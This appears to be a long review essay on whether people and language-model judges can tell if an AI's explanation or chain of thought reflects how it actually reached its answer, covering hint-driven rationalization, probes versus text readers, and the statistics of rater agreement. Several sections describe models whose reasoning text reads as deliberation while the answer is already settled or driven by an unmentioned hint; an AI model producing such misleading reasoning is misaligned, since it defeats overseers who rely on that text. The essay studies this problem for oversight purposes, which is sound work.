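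Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, came closer to a swap. They gave three small language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option, and looked at cases in which the model chose that option. In only some of these cases had the model given a different answer without the hint. A reader who sees the hint and a matching answer has to use the chain of thought to tell which cases these are. For two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed every chain that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

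One study compared GPT-5 nano, which read a model's chain of thought, with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A probe applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano on all three models, although the margin was smaller for Llama. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the whole chain.

The internal activity therefore seems to contain information that is hard to find in the text. But the comparison was uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled examples while GPT-5 nano only got instructions, so a trained text reader might have found more. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that would have given the same answer without the hint may still have used the hint when it was there, much as the tiny model's output had two sufficient causes.

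How much the text reveals also varies with the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer at each point in its chain of thought. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the same point and reported which answer, if any, the first model had reached. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes for DeepSeek-R1 were often right from the start, while the text still read like open deliberation. Gemini's accuracy caught up later in the text. The two methods' rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the paper's measure, where zero means equal rates. On graduate-level science questions, the difference was only 0.012.

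For another model, GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions did not always close the gap. Some of the gap also comes from the instructions, since Gemini could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer.

Even a close match between an explanation and a model's internal activity can be weak evidence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down the activity of five language models into features that roughly correspond to concepts. They identified the features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought, then removed them and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. When one measure of overlap was above its median, the fall was above its median 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. If a rater knew only whether the overlap was high or low, the ceiling would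 be about 0.08. In a case study, they also found that the chain of thought did not always mention the shared concepts that mattered.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which steps in a chain of thought changed the outcome. Their first example is two steps from one model's attempt at a geometry problem. One step mentions a possible error in the problem setup and proposes checking again, and the other mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checks. Checking the setup did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but checking point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

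To find such steps, Du and colleagues collected 1,800 answers to 180 maths problems from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and repeated the process with larger versions. At each step, they had the model finish its answer 50 times to estimate the step's advantage, which is how much the step changed the probability of the original answer.

With 50 attempts before a step and 50 after it, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.1. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring points where the probability seemed level, and looked for jumps between levels. They called a step consequential if they could locate the jump at that step and were at least 95% sure that it exceeded 0.1.

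Only about 2% of steps met this standard. When Du and colleagues split the 50 attempts in half, about 99% of the steps they picked using one half also qualified on the other. But the standard is so strict that it probably misses many steps with moderate effects. In simulations, it detected only about half of the jumps of 0.15 and three quarters of the jumps of 0.2.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the consequential steps by reading. They gave each model the problem, the correct answer, the full response and the step in question, but none of the measurements. Four models, the judges, were only instructed to rate the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The critics were the same four models with additional training on measured examples.

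Accuracy would be a poor way to score readers' judgments, because a reader who flagged no steps would be right about 98% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are flagged. If 20 of 1,000 steps are consequential and a reader flags 40 steps, including 10 of those 20, precision is 10/40, or 25%, and recall is 10/20, or 50%.

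Flagging more steps raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off as the reader flags steps in order from most to least important. A perfect ranking scores 1. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that a random ranking scores the share of positive cases, which is about 0.02 here.

Even someone who knew every step's true advantage would not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of attempts. To allow for this, Du and colleagues used half of the attempts to predict labels based on the other half. The resulting noise ceiling is the score expected from repeating the experiment. It differs from the information ceiling, which is the best score anyone could get by reading.

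| Source of the ranking | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 0.02 |
| Best judge, all answers | 0.065 to 0.080 |
| Critics, right answers | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Critics, wrong answers | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Repeating the experiment (noise ceiling) | roughly 0.5 to 0.6 |

The scores for wrong answers come from the same benchmarks as the training data. On AMC 23, a maths benchmark that the critics had not trained on, the scores ranged more widely, from 0.18 to 0.32.

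The best judge scored six to nine times below the noise ceiling. The critics read the same text and did much better overall, so the text contained clues that the judges did not know how to use. The judges' low scores alone would therefore not show that the text contains little information. Human raters without feedback could also fail to use such clues.

On wrong answers, the critics reached about half of the noise ceiling. When they flagged only their top-ranked 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, almost as many as repeating the experiment would find. Models often seem to invent a wrong answer at the end, so a critic can score well by flagging the step where it appears. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores.

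On correct answers, the critics reached only 10% to 20% of the noise ceiling, and only 8% to 16% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. Larger critics did little better than the smallest. Du and colleagues suggest that the text may hold little usable information about which steps mattered.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. A critic's score shows only the minimum that the text reveals, because a better reader might find more. When Du and colleagues instead measured each step's effect on the chance of a correct answer, the score improved with the size of the critic, from 0.028 to 0.092, so the text can contain signals that smaller critics miss.

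The same broad pattern appeared with answers from Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, which produces much longer chains of thought, only about 0.5% of steps were consequential. In that mode, the critics scored between 0.037 and 0.066 overall on the benchmark used for training, against a noise ceiling of about 0.3.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a different pattern for *FaithCoT-Bench*, where a language-model judge did worse when the model's answer was wrong. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the judge there was compared with human annotation rather than with a measured effect on the answer.

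A chain of thought can also look like deliberation when the outcome is already settled. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B whether the people who wrote 100 online posts were in the wrong. In one version of the question, they mentioned that an expert thought the writer was not. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the expert's opinion and in 15% of responses with it. In one of the responses with the expert's opinion, the model weighed the arguments for several paragraphs, although the probability of its final answer stayed close to 1 throughout. A rater would have no obvious way to tell that the weighing made no difference.

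The chains of thought in Du and colleagues' experiments came from small models, mostly working on maths. All the readers were language models too, so any conclusion about people is an inference. Levy and colleagues' deletion test provides some direct evidence about people. Its 80 readers picked the influential step out of four 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. This fits the judges' poor results, but it doesn't show whether the text contained little information about which step mattered or the readers didn't know what to look for. Training people on steps with measured effects, as Du and colleagues trained their critics, would help to separate these explanations.

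## What raters respond to when they cannot see the mechanism

Raters who cannot tell whether a model really added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 are still unlikely to leave the rating blank. They will probably check that the steps lead to 95, then give the explanation a 5. That would be a sensible rating of whether the explanation supports the answer, but not of whether it describes how the model reached it.

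In what psychologists call attribute substitution, people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, often without noticing. One hypothesis is that people do this when they rate faithfulness, and they might be answering any of several easier questions. Each possibility predicts how ratings should change when researchers alter what raters see but keep the model the same.

| Question the rater may be answering | Prediction |
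|---|---|
| Does the explanation support the answer? | Ratings fall if the explanation is paired with an answer it does not support |
| Is the answer right? | Ratings fall when the rater learns that the answer is wrong |
| Would I have reasoned this way? | Ratings rise if the explanation uses the rater's own method |
| Is the text fluent and detailed? | Ratings rise when an editor polishes the text without changing its content |
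| Do I trust the system? | Ratings of the same explanation fall if the rater hears that the system is unreliable |

Fluent explanations often support correct answers, so a study has to separate fluency from correctness to show which one raters follow. Comparing ratings with a measure of the mechanism can show that ratings fail to track faithfulness, but it can't show what they track instead.

### Support for the answer

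The best evidence about support comes from *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), although that study was designed to test whether automatic scores for explanations agree with people's opinions. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated 15 question-answering systems, with five workers per system. Each system answered questions from Wikipedia articles and, as an explanation, listed the sentences that supported its answer. Workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation helped them understand how the model came up with its answer.

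Five of the 15 systems had no model behind them. Schuff and colleagues put their outputs together from correct answers and sentences that human annotators had chosen, or from random ones. Four of these systems had the following average ratings:

| | Annotators' sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Random answer | 2.1 | 2.4 |

No model had produced these answers, so workers had no model's process to understand. Yet correct answers with relevant sentences scored 6.1, and only two of the ten real systems scored higher. The rating fell by about four points when random text replaced either the answer or the sentences. Correct answers with random sentences scored only 2.3. Only the combination that scored 6.1 had explanations that supported the answers.

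Five workers per system is not many, but a gap of four points on a seven-point scale is hard to put down to chance. Workers also paid attention to the wording of the question. When they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, random answers with relevant sentences scored 5.4, presumably because the sentences exposed the error. One worker complained about the process, saying that an explanation "doesn't really state how it came up with this answer", but the reason they gave, that it only told them about other fights, concerns a lack of support for the answer.

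Some rating schemes ask raters whether an explanation fits the model's answer, not whether it describes how the model reached that answer. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) asked crowdworkers which answer an explanation justifies, and treated a mismatch with the model's answer as a lack of faithfulness. A mismatch is a reasonable warning sign, but a match is weak evidence of faithfulness. The carrying explanation would pass this test, and so could the explanations written by people, which make up more than half of the 3,500 in the collection and were not produced by any model.

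### Correctness of the answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, told 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to ignore whether the model was right. The students saw a model's predictions about film reviews or people's incomes alongside the true labels, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the model "thought what it did". The average rating for film reviews was 4.44 when the model was right and 4.12 when it was wrong; for incomes, it was 5.09 and 4.64. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the instruction may have worked. But both averages were higher when the model was right, as expected if correctness influenced the ratings, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

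Raters who do not know the right answer can only go by what they believe. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose explanations came from GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants in the main study rated from 1 to 7 whether each response offered good justification for its answer. When responses included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

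Other responses came with links to sources that participants could check. Those who clicked on a link rated the justification at 5.04 for correct answers and 4.08 for wrong ones. Those who did not click gave 5.29 and 4.87. The larger gap among people who clicked suggests that raters do penalise a wrong answer when they can detect it, although participants chose whether to click. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants say before each problem whether they know the answer immediately, might be able to solve it or cannot solve it. Researchers could use the same question to see whether correctness affects ratings mainly among people who know the answer.

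The Theta study also suggests that people easily mistake a justification for an account of the process. To produce the explanations, the researchers chose an answer, right or wrong, and asked ChatGPT why it was correct, so no explanation could describe how Theta had reached the answer. But one participant criticised the one-sentence answers because they "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", and seems to have assumed that the longer responses did.

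### The rater's own way of reasoning

Someone who would have added 36 and 59 by carrying may recognise their own method in the explanation and assume the model used it too. The equivalent for images is judging a saliency map, which highlights parts of an image, by whether the highlights fall where the rater would have looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that where the highlights fall can depend very little on what the model has learned. The researchers replaced all the learned weights in the classifier Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same throughout.

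They also trained models on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so that the models could memorise the training images but only guess on new ones. Some saliency maps still traced the shape of the digit. An edge detector, which involves no classifier, produced pictures that looked much like some of the maps.

This test repeats the model swap with real explanation methods. A rater who approves of a map because it outlines the bird in a photograph would also approve of it after the model's weights were randomized. But nobody rated the maps, so the test is not evidence of what raters do.

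Some methods, including plain gradients, passed the test, while others gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of the bird remained visible, but whether a pixel counted for or against the model's prediction soon bore no relation to the original map. Someone looking for the bird could easily miss this sign that the model had changed.

It is less certain that raters compare explanations with their own reasoning. Researchers could test this directly by having raters solve each problem first, recording their method, and then checking whether they prefer explanations that use it.

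### Fluency, detail and trust

Brassard and colleagues note that well-written explanations typically score high on everything else too. To weaken that link, they had GPT-3.5 polish 500 of their explanations, instructing it to improve only the fluency. Comparing ratings of the polished and original versions would be a fair test of whether raters respond to fluency. Surface features can also affect how people read highlights. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which word length distorted people's judgments of a word's importance based on a highlight.

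Raters can also be lenient toward fluent explanations that contradict themselves. In the Theta study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Contradictory explanations averaged 5.13, against 5.59 for consistent ones. Some participants evidently noticed the contradictions, but the penalty was less than half a point, whereas irrelevant sentences lowered ratings by about four points in Schuff and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions, but raters may check an explanation's relevance more carefully than its consistency.

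People also report that they understand a system when they have seen no explanation of it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, and most of them had help from a simulated AI. The 19 participants who saw only its recommendations gave an average of 3.67 out of 5 to the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", and the 65 who also saw explanations gave 3.84. Most of the reported understanding must have come from something other than the explanations, perhaps a general impression of the system or a guess about how such systems work.

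Trust was not a stable basis for judging explanations either. The AI explained itself with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and they trusted it slightly more with the photographs (3.55 against 3.40). In another, 65 people made their own decisions, and they trusted it more with the ingredients (3.68 against 3.44). If faithfulness ratings reflect trust, the task raters are given could change which explanations they rate highest.

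Asking raters to think aloud might help identify the cue, but it may also change how they judge the explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations.

In Aziz's (2026) master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, eight participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trust for 100 cases of hate speech classification. They judged each case with only a label from a classifier called BERT and with three kinds of explanation from a GPT model. The explanations scored higher than the label alone on all three scales. When the classification was wrong, trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was correct.

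Aziz concludes that fluency strongly influences credibility. That may be true, but the study compared some explanation with none, so it cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of content. Giving the GPT model word-importance scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The scores may have made the explanations more accurate, or only made them look more technical.

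### Whether ratings track the mechanism

If raters judge support when the form asks about faithfulness, the harm depends on how well support corresponds to influence on the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. For each step in a chain of thought, they adjusted the model's weights to weaken the information in that step. If they had only deleted the step from the text, the model could still have recalled the same information from its weights. They then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell when the model answered without writing a chain of thought.

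Fifteen volunteers, all master's or PhD students familiar with language technology, rated how far each of 100 reasoning steps from two small Llama models supported the model's answer. The correlation between their ratings and the measured effects of unlearning the steps was 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely were excluded. Levy and colleagues' readers, who did little better than chance at picking influential steps, may also have relied on how well a step seemed to support the answer.

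Both correlations are low, probably in part because of the study's design. Each step had only one rater, so noise in individual judgements would have weakened the correlations. The sample also contained 60 steps with large effects, 20 with moderate effects and 20 with effects in the opposite direction, but none with little effect. The 0.27 correlation therefore mainly reflects how well support ratings separate large effects from moderate ones, rather than steps that matter from steps that don't. The study is evidence that support is a poor guide to influence. The raters did not judge faithfulness, so the study cannot show that they would substitute support for influence when doing so.

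Hase and Bansal compared ratings with a more practical measure, participants' ability to predict the model's output for an altered input. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. These results are compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one.

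Results for the individual methods were also mixed. For income predictions, LIME had the highest average rating and improved accuracy by about 11 points. A combination of four methods had the second-highest rating but made almost no difference to accuracy.

In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, most participants preferred explanations that listed ingredients to ones that showed photographs. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. This is good evidence that people can prefer a less useful explanation. The study did not test faithfulness, because the researchers had simulated the AI.

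Aziz found correlations below 0.03 between participants' faithfulness ratings and "ground-truth faithfulness". That measure was based on words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label, and the classifier may have used different words. The result therefore cannot show that participants failed to recognise unfaithful explanations. If anything, it is slight evidence against the idea that participants favoured explanations that matched human reasoning, although the annotators and participants were different people.

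Schuff and colleagues found that most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The explanation scores mainly measured overlap with sentences annotators had chosen. The weak correlations show that these scores are a poor substitute for human ratings, but neither measured the model's mechanism.

### Measuring plausibility for its own sake

For some purposes, researchers should measure plausibility. A child who asks a tutoring program for help with 36 + 59 needs an explanation they can follow. Learning to carry the 1 will probably help them more than learning to combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit, even though the program added the numbers the second way.

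Schuff and colleagues make a broader case for asking people. They draw on Hilton's account of explanation, which has two stages, first working out the causes of something and then communicating them to a particular person. The second stage can fail even if the first succeeds. A perfect explanation in Spanish, for example, is useless to someone who speaks only English. They also point out that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it would benefit them.

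*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. For example, a person can see that a highlight covers the water and not the boat, even if that seems odd. The main problem it raises is that some wrong predictions come with plausible explanations, and that choosing methods for their plausibility makes such cases more common. It suggests that explanations should instead look convincing when the model is right and unconvincing when it is wrong, so that plausibility becomes a useful signal.

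Where faithfulness is too hard to measure, researchers should leave it unmeasured rather than use plausibility ratings in its place. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit the explanations that language models give of their own answers, partly because a model can respond differently each time. The designers of the tutoring program can still ask teachers whether its explanations are clear and report the result as clarity. The same ratings, reported as faithfulness, would mislead a bank that wants to know why its model refuses loans.

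## Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose ten people rate two explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. All ten give a 5 to the explanation that describes carrying the 1, and a 2 to the one that describes combining a rough estimate with the last digit. They agree perfectly, but Anthropic's researchers found something much closer to the second process inside the model. All ten therefore ranked the explanations in the wrong order, and nobody could tell this from the ratings alone.

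### Agreement from a shared cue

A simple model shows how far agreement and accuracy can come apart. Let a rating be

R = aP + bF + noise,

where P is the explanation's plausibility and F its faithfulness, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The weights a and b set how strongly raters respond to each. The noise is whatever makes one rater's score differ from another's for the same explanation, and it has no relation to P or F.

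Suppose raters respond to plausibility alone, so a = 1 and b = 0. Let the noise have a variance of 0.25, and let plausibility and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.1. (These values are only illustrative.) The intraclass correlation, or the explanations' share of the variation in ratings, is then

1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

The correlation between one person's ratings and faithfulness is

0.1 / √1.25 = 0.09.

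The raters agree well, but their ratings carry almost no information about faithfulness.

The same agreement is also compatible with excellent ratings. Each group in this table has an intraclass correlation of 0.80:

| What raters respond to | One rater's correlation with faithfulness | Correlation for the average of ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility only | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Both equally (a = b = 0.67) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
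| Faithfulness only | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A researcher who knew only their raters' level of agreement could not tell which row described those raters. To find out, they would need to measure faithfulness separately for at least some of the explanations.

The result would also depend on the explanations they chose. If plausibility and faithfulness correlated at 0.8 in some collection, ratings based only on plausibility would correlate at 0.72 with faithfulness, and the raters would look like good judges of faithfulness in that collection.

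Raters can agree without using the same cue. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the agreement between judges and found that it depends heavily on how strongly the available cues correlate with one another. Suppose one rater responds to fluency and another to whether the answer is right, and the two cues correlate at 0.7. With the same noise as before, the raters' scores correlate at 0.7 / 1.25 = 0.56, although neither rater considers the other's cue.

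Agreement also rises when the explanations differ more in plausibility. If adding some absurd explanations raised the variance of plausibility from 1 to 4, the intraclass correlation would rise from 0.80 to 4 / 4.25 = 0.94, even though the same raters were judging in the same way.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect with a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on error-free verdicts to show how much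 of its value comes from the answers. For faithfulness, that would require explanations whose faithfulness the researcher already knew.

### The limits of averaging and noise correction

Reliability does matter, because very noisy ratings cannot track anything closely. In the model,

corr(R, F) = √reliability × corr(S, F),

where S = aP + bF is the part of the rating that raters share. The noise makes ratings vary more but adds nothing to their covariance with faithfulness, so it shrinks the correlation by the factor √reliability. Since corr(S, F) cannot exceed 1, a reliability of 0.25 limits the correlation with faithfulness to 0.5, and a reliability of 0.80 limits it to 0.89. The raters who respond only to plausibility are far below that limit because their corr(S, F) is only 0.1.

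Averaging several raters improves the first factor and leaves the second alone. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

where ICC is the intraclass correlation for one rater. For ten raters, that is 8 / 8.2, or about 0.98. Their average has a correlation of about 0.10 with faithfulness, compared with 0.09 for one rater, and no number of raters could take it past 0.10. A high reliability for an average can also hide poor agreement between individuals. Eighty raters with an intraclass correlation of only 0.10 would produce an average with a reliability of 0.90.

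Another way to see the problem is to ask how many independent raters a panel is worth. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for this,

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of raters. Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, and in this model an error is the gap between a rating and the explanation's faithfulness. Most of that gap is the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, which is the same for every rater, so ρ is 1.8 / 2.05, or about 0.88. Ten raters are then worth about 1.12 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth less than 1.14.

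Averaging can also obscure the scores of the one rater who is right. Suppose nine of the ten raters respond only to plausibility and the tenth responds only to faithfulness. The tenth rater's scores correlate with faithfulness at 0.89, but the panel's average correlates with it at only 0.20. The tenth rater's scores also correlate with each of the other raters' scores at only 0.08, so a researcher checking for careless raters might well remove the tenth. Agreement would rise, but the average's correlation with faithfulness would halve to 0.10.

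*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings of AI responses, include only the three annotators who agreed most, out of as many as five. This selection is sensible if people disagree because some of them are careless, but harmful if a minority has noticed something the others missed.

Researchers can divide a correlation by √reliability to correct it for noise instead of hiring more raters. In the first example, this gives 0.09 / √0.80 = 0.10, the correlation that an endless supply of similar raters would produce. Psychologists call the average score over endless repetitions the "true score", even though the scores may not measure the construct. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) argues against routine use of the correction, partly because a corrected correlation is not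 a correlation between constructs.

The correction is most misleading when researchers apply it to two sets of ratings. Suppose two people rate the same explanations by plausibility and their scores correlate at 0.80. Correcting for the noise in both gives 0.80 / 0.80 = 1. A researcher could read this as proof that both people measure faithfulness perfectly apart from noise, even though both rated plausibility instead.

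Correcting for noise can still show whether noise plausibly explains a weak result. Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between support ratings and the effect of unlearning a step. Noise must have lowered this correlation, but noise in the ratings could have reduced it from 0.5 only if the ratings' reliability were as low as (0.15 / 0.5)² = 0.09.

### Eighty readers and fifty questions

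Levy and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison between people's agreement and a measured answer. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. Participants saw a problem and the start of a model's chain of thought, up to a highlighted target step. They then had to pick which of four earlier steps, if absent, would have made the model write a significantly different target step.

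Levy and colleagues used their removal test to determine the correct answers, so they knew that only one of the four steps affected the target step. As a hint, participants also saw the opening words of what the model wrote when that step was removed. Eighty people answered 50 of these questions and three attention checks.

The 80 people answered 29.0% of these questions correctly on average (95% interval about 27% to 31%), slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. If everyone had the same 29% chance on every question, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Some people may therefore have been a little better than others, but even the top score could be partly due to luck.

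Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Participants spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Participants with a STEM background scored 28%, and those without one scored 30%. The 68 participants already familiar with models' reasoning text scored 29%, and the other 12 scored 30%. People who expected to do well did no better than the rest.

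The participants nonetheless agreed far more than guessing would produce. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option. If 80 people guessed independently, this would happen on about one question in 200,000. But the shared choice was right on only 10 of those 25 questions, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions but would fit 21 out of 50.)

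With only 25 questions, a result of 10 right gives a 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate of 23% to 59%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. Levy and colleagues also report that the most popular choice was right on 20 of all 50 questions (40%). The interval for that result is 28% to 54%, and guessing would produce 20 or more right answers only about 1.4% of the time.

The consensus is therefore probably somewhat informative. It was right more often than the average participant, as averaging noisy answers should make it. But the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because the 50 questions came from only 15 maths problems and some used the same chain of thought. A consensus that is wrong on six questions out of ten would also be a poor guide to what the model did.

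The most popular choice was right as often on questions with low agreement as on questions with high agreement. If it was right on 20 of the 50 questions overall and on 10 of the 25 with high agreement, it must also have been right on 10 of the 25 with low agreement. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference in either direction, but there is no sign that researchers could find the right answers by keeping only the questions on which people agree.

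Accuracy differed most between the two language models. Participants got 37.8% of questions right on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. On the Qwen questions, the steps that looked crucial were apparently less likely than the others to be crucial. In the shared-cue model, plausibility may correlate positively with the measured property for one language model and negatively for another. With only about 25 questions for each, a few popular wrong answers could also explain much of the gap.

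### Easy problems, untrained readers and a single test

Two of the questions show what kind of mistake people made. In one, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target step works out that Charleston has 4 times 20. People most often chose an early step stating the ratio between the two cities. But the chain of thought repeats the ratio just before the target step, so removing the first mention made little difference. The crucial step was "Seattle has 20 sheep." A careful reader might have noticed the repetition, so this question does not show that the text lacked the necessary information.

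In the other question, a model worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most people traced that sentence to the step that calculated the discounted price of a glass. The right answer was the model's opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without that remark, the model went straight on to state the total cost.

It is hard to see how anyone could have known this from the text, or to tell how much it matters. Suppose the model gave "Wait" a 51% probability of starting its next step and "Therefore" a 49% probability. Because the model always had to choose the most probable word, removing almost anything earlier might change its choice, and the test would then record a complete change of meaning. Sampling the step many times, with and without the earlier remark, would show whether the remark had a large or tiny effect.

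Repeating the test would also show how reliable the answer key is. Levy and colleagues have no noise ceiling like the one Du and colleagues estimated. If a different but equally reasonable removal test picked another step on a third of the questions, even a perfect reader of the model would score well below 100%.

The maths problems were deliberately easy so that participants could concentrate on how the steps were connected. But on easy problems the steps may have little influence on the answer. Du and colleagues tested three small Qwen models and found that responses to GSM8K problems were less likely than responses to harder competition problems to contain a step with a substantial effect on the final answer. They suggest that the reasoning on easy problems is largely superfluous. The model that priced the glasses might have answered $64 with or without its opening remark. A participant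 could therefore be wrong about the next sentence and still have a good idea of what the answer depended on.

Harder problems would make the steps matter more, but fewer people could follow them, and a study of readers who can't follow the maths is no better a test of whether text reveals a mechanism.

Most participants had a degree, and most had seen reasoning text before, but Levy and colleagues did not recruit people who study how language models work. Participants' accuracy did not change reliably over the test, which is unsurprising because nobody received feedback on their answers. Training might help people, as it helped Du and colleagues' critics. The experiment is good evidence that untrained readers can share a confident and mistaken view of a chain of thought, but it doesn't show how well readers could do with training.

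### Language-model judges and their human panels

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and often validate these judges by correlating their scores with people's. The shared-cue model shows how this can lead them to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a researcher has the average ratings of ten people who respond only to plausibility, and wants to choose between two judges, each as noisy as a single person. One judge responds only to plausibility and the other only to faithfulness. The first correlates with the human average at 0.88 and the second at 0.09, so the researcher would choose the first, even though only the second responds to faithfulness.

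Averaging a judge's own scores would not reveal the mistake. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays repeatedly. Each judge needed only one or two scores per essay to be consistent with itself, but averaging more scores did not make it as accurate as a second human rater. On the Portuguese essays, every judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correcting each judge's scores against 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that this method could fix. Doing the same for faithfulness would require 30 to 100 explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

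Several judges can also agree because they share a way of scoring that other judges don't. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models and three people assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with one another about comprehensiveness more than the people did (alpha was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the models followed a shared pattern of their own instead of human judgement.

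That may be true, but noise matters here. If we treat 0.09 as one person's reliability, the average of three people has a reliability of about 0.23, and no judge could expect a correlation above 0.48 with that average. The models' results look less poor against that limit, and ratings this noisy cannot show whether the models were wrong.

Agreement with people can also come from features unrelated to the construct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors using only the surface form of AI responses. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two responses. In RewardBench, another benchmark of paired responses, the designers tried to ensure that always picking the longer response would not work, but always picking the shorter one was then right 59.7% of the time.

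Chen and colleagues propose a stricter, two-part check. A judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged and change after a small edit that alters it. They prove that passing the first part guarantees nothing about the second. Their seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and people decided which edits should change the verdict. Under a common standard of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that left the construct unchanged, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the construct.

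For faithfulness, the model swap is an extreme version of the second part, because the correct verdict changes while the text stays the same. A judge that sees only the text and always gives the same text the same verdict would be perfectly consistent, but its verdict would never change when the model was swapped.

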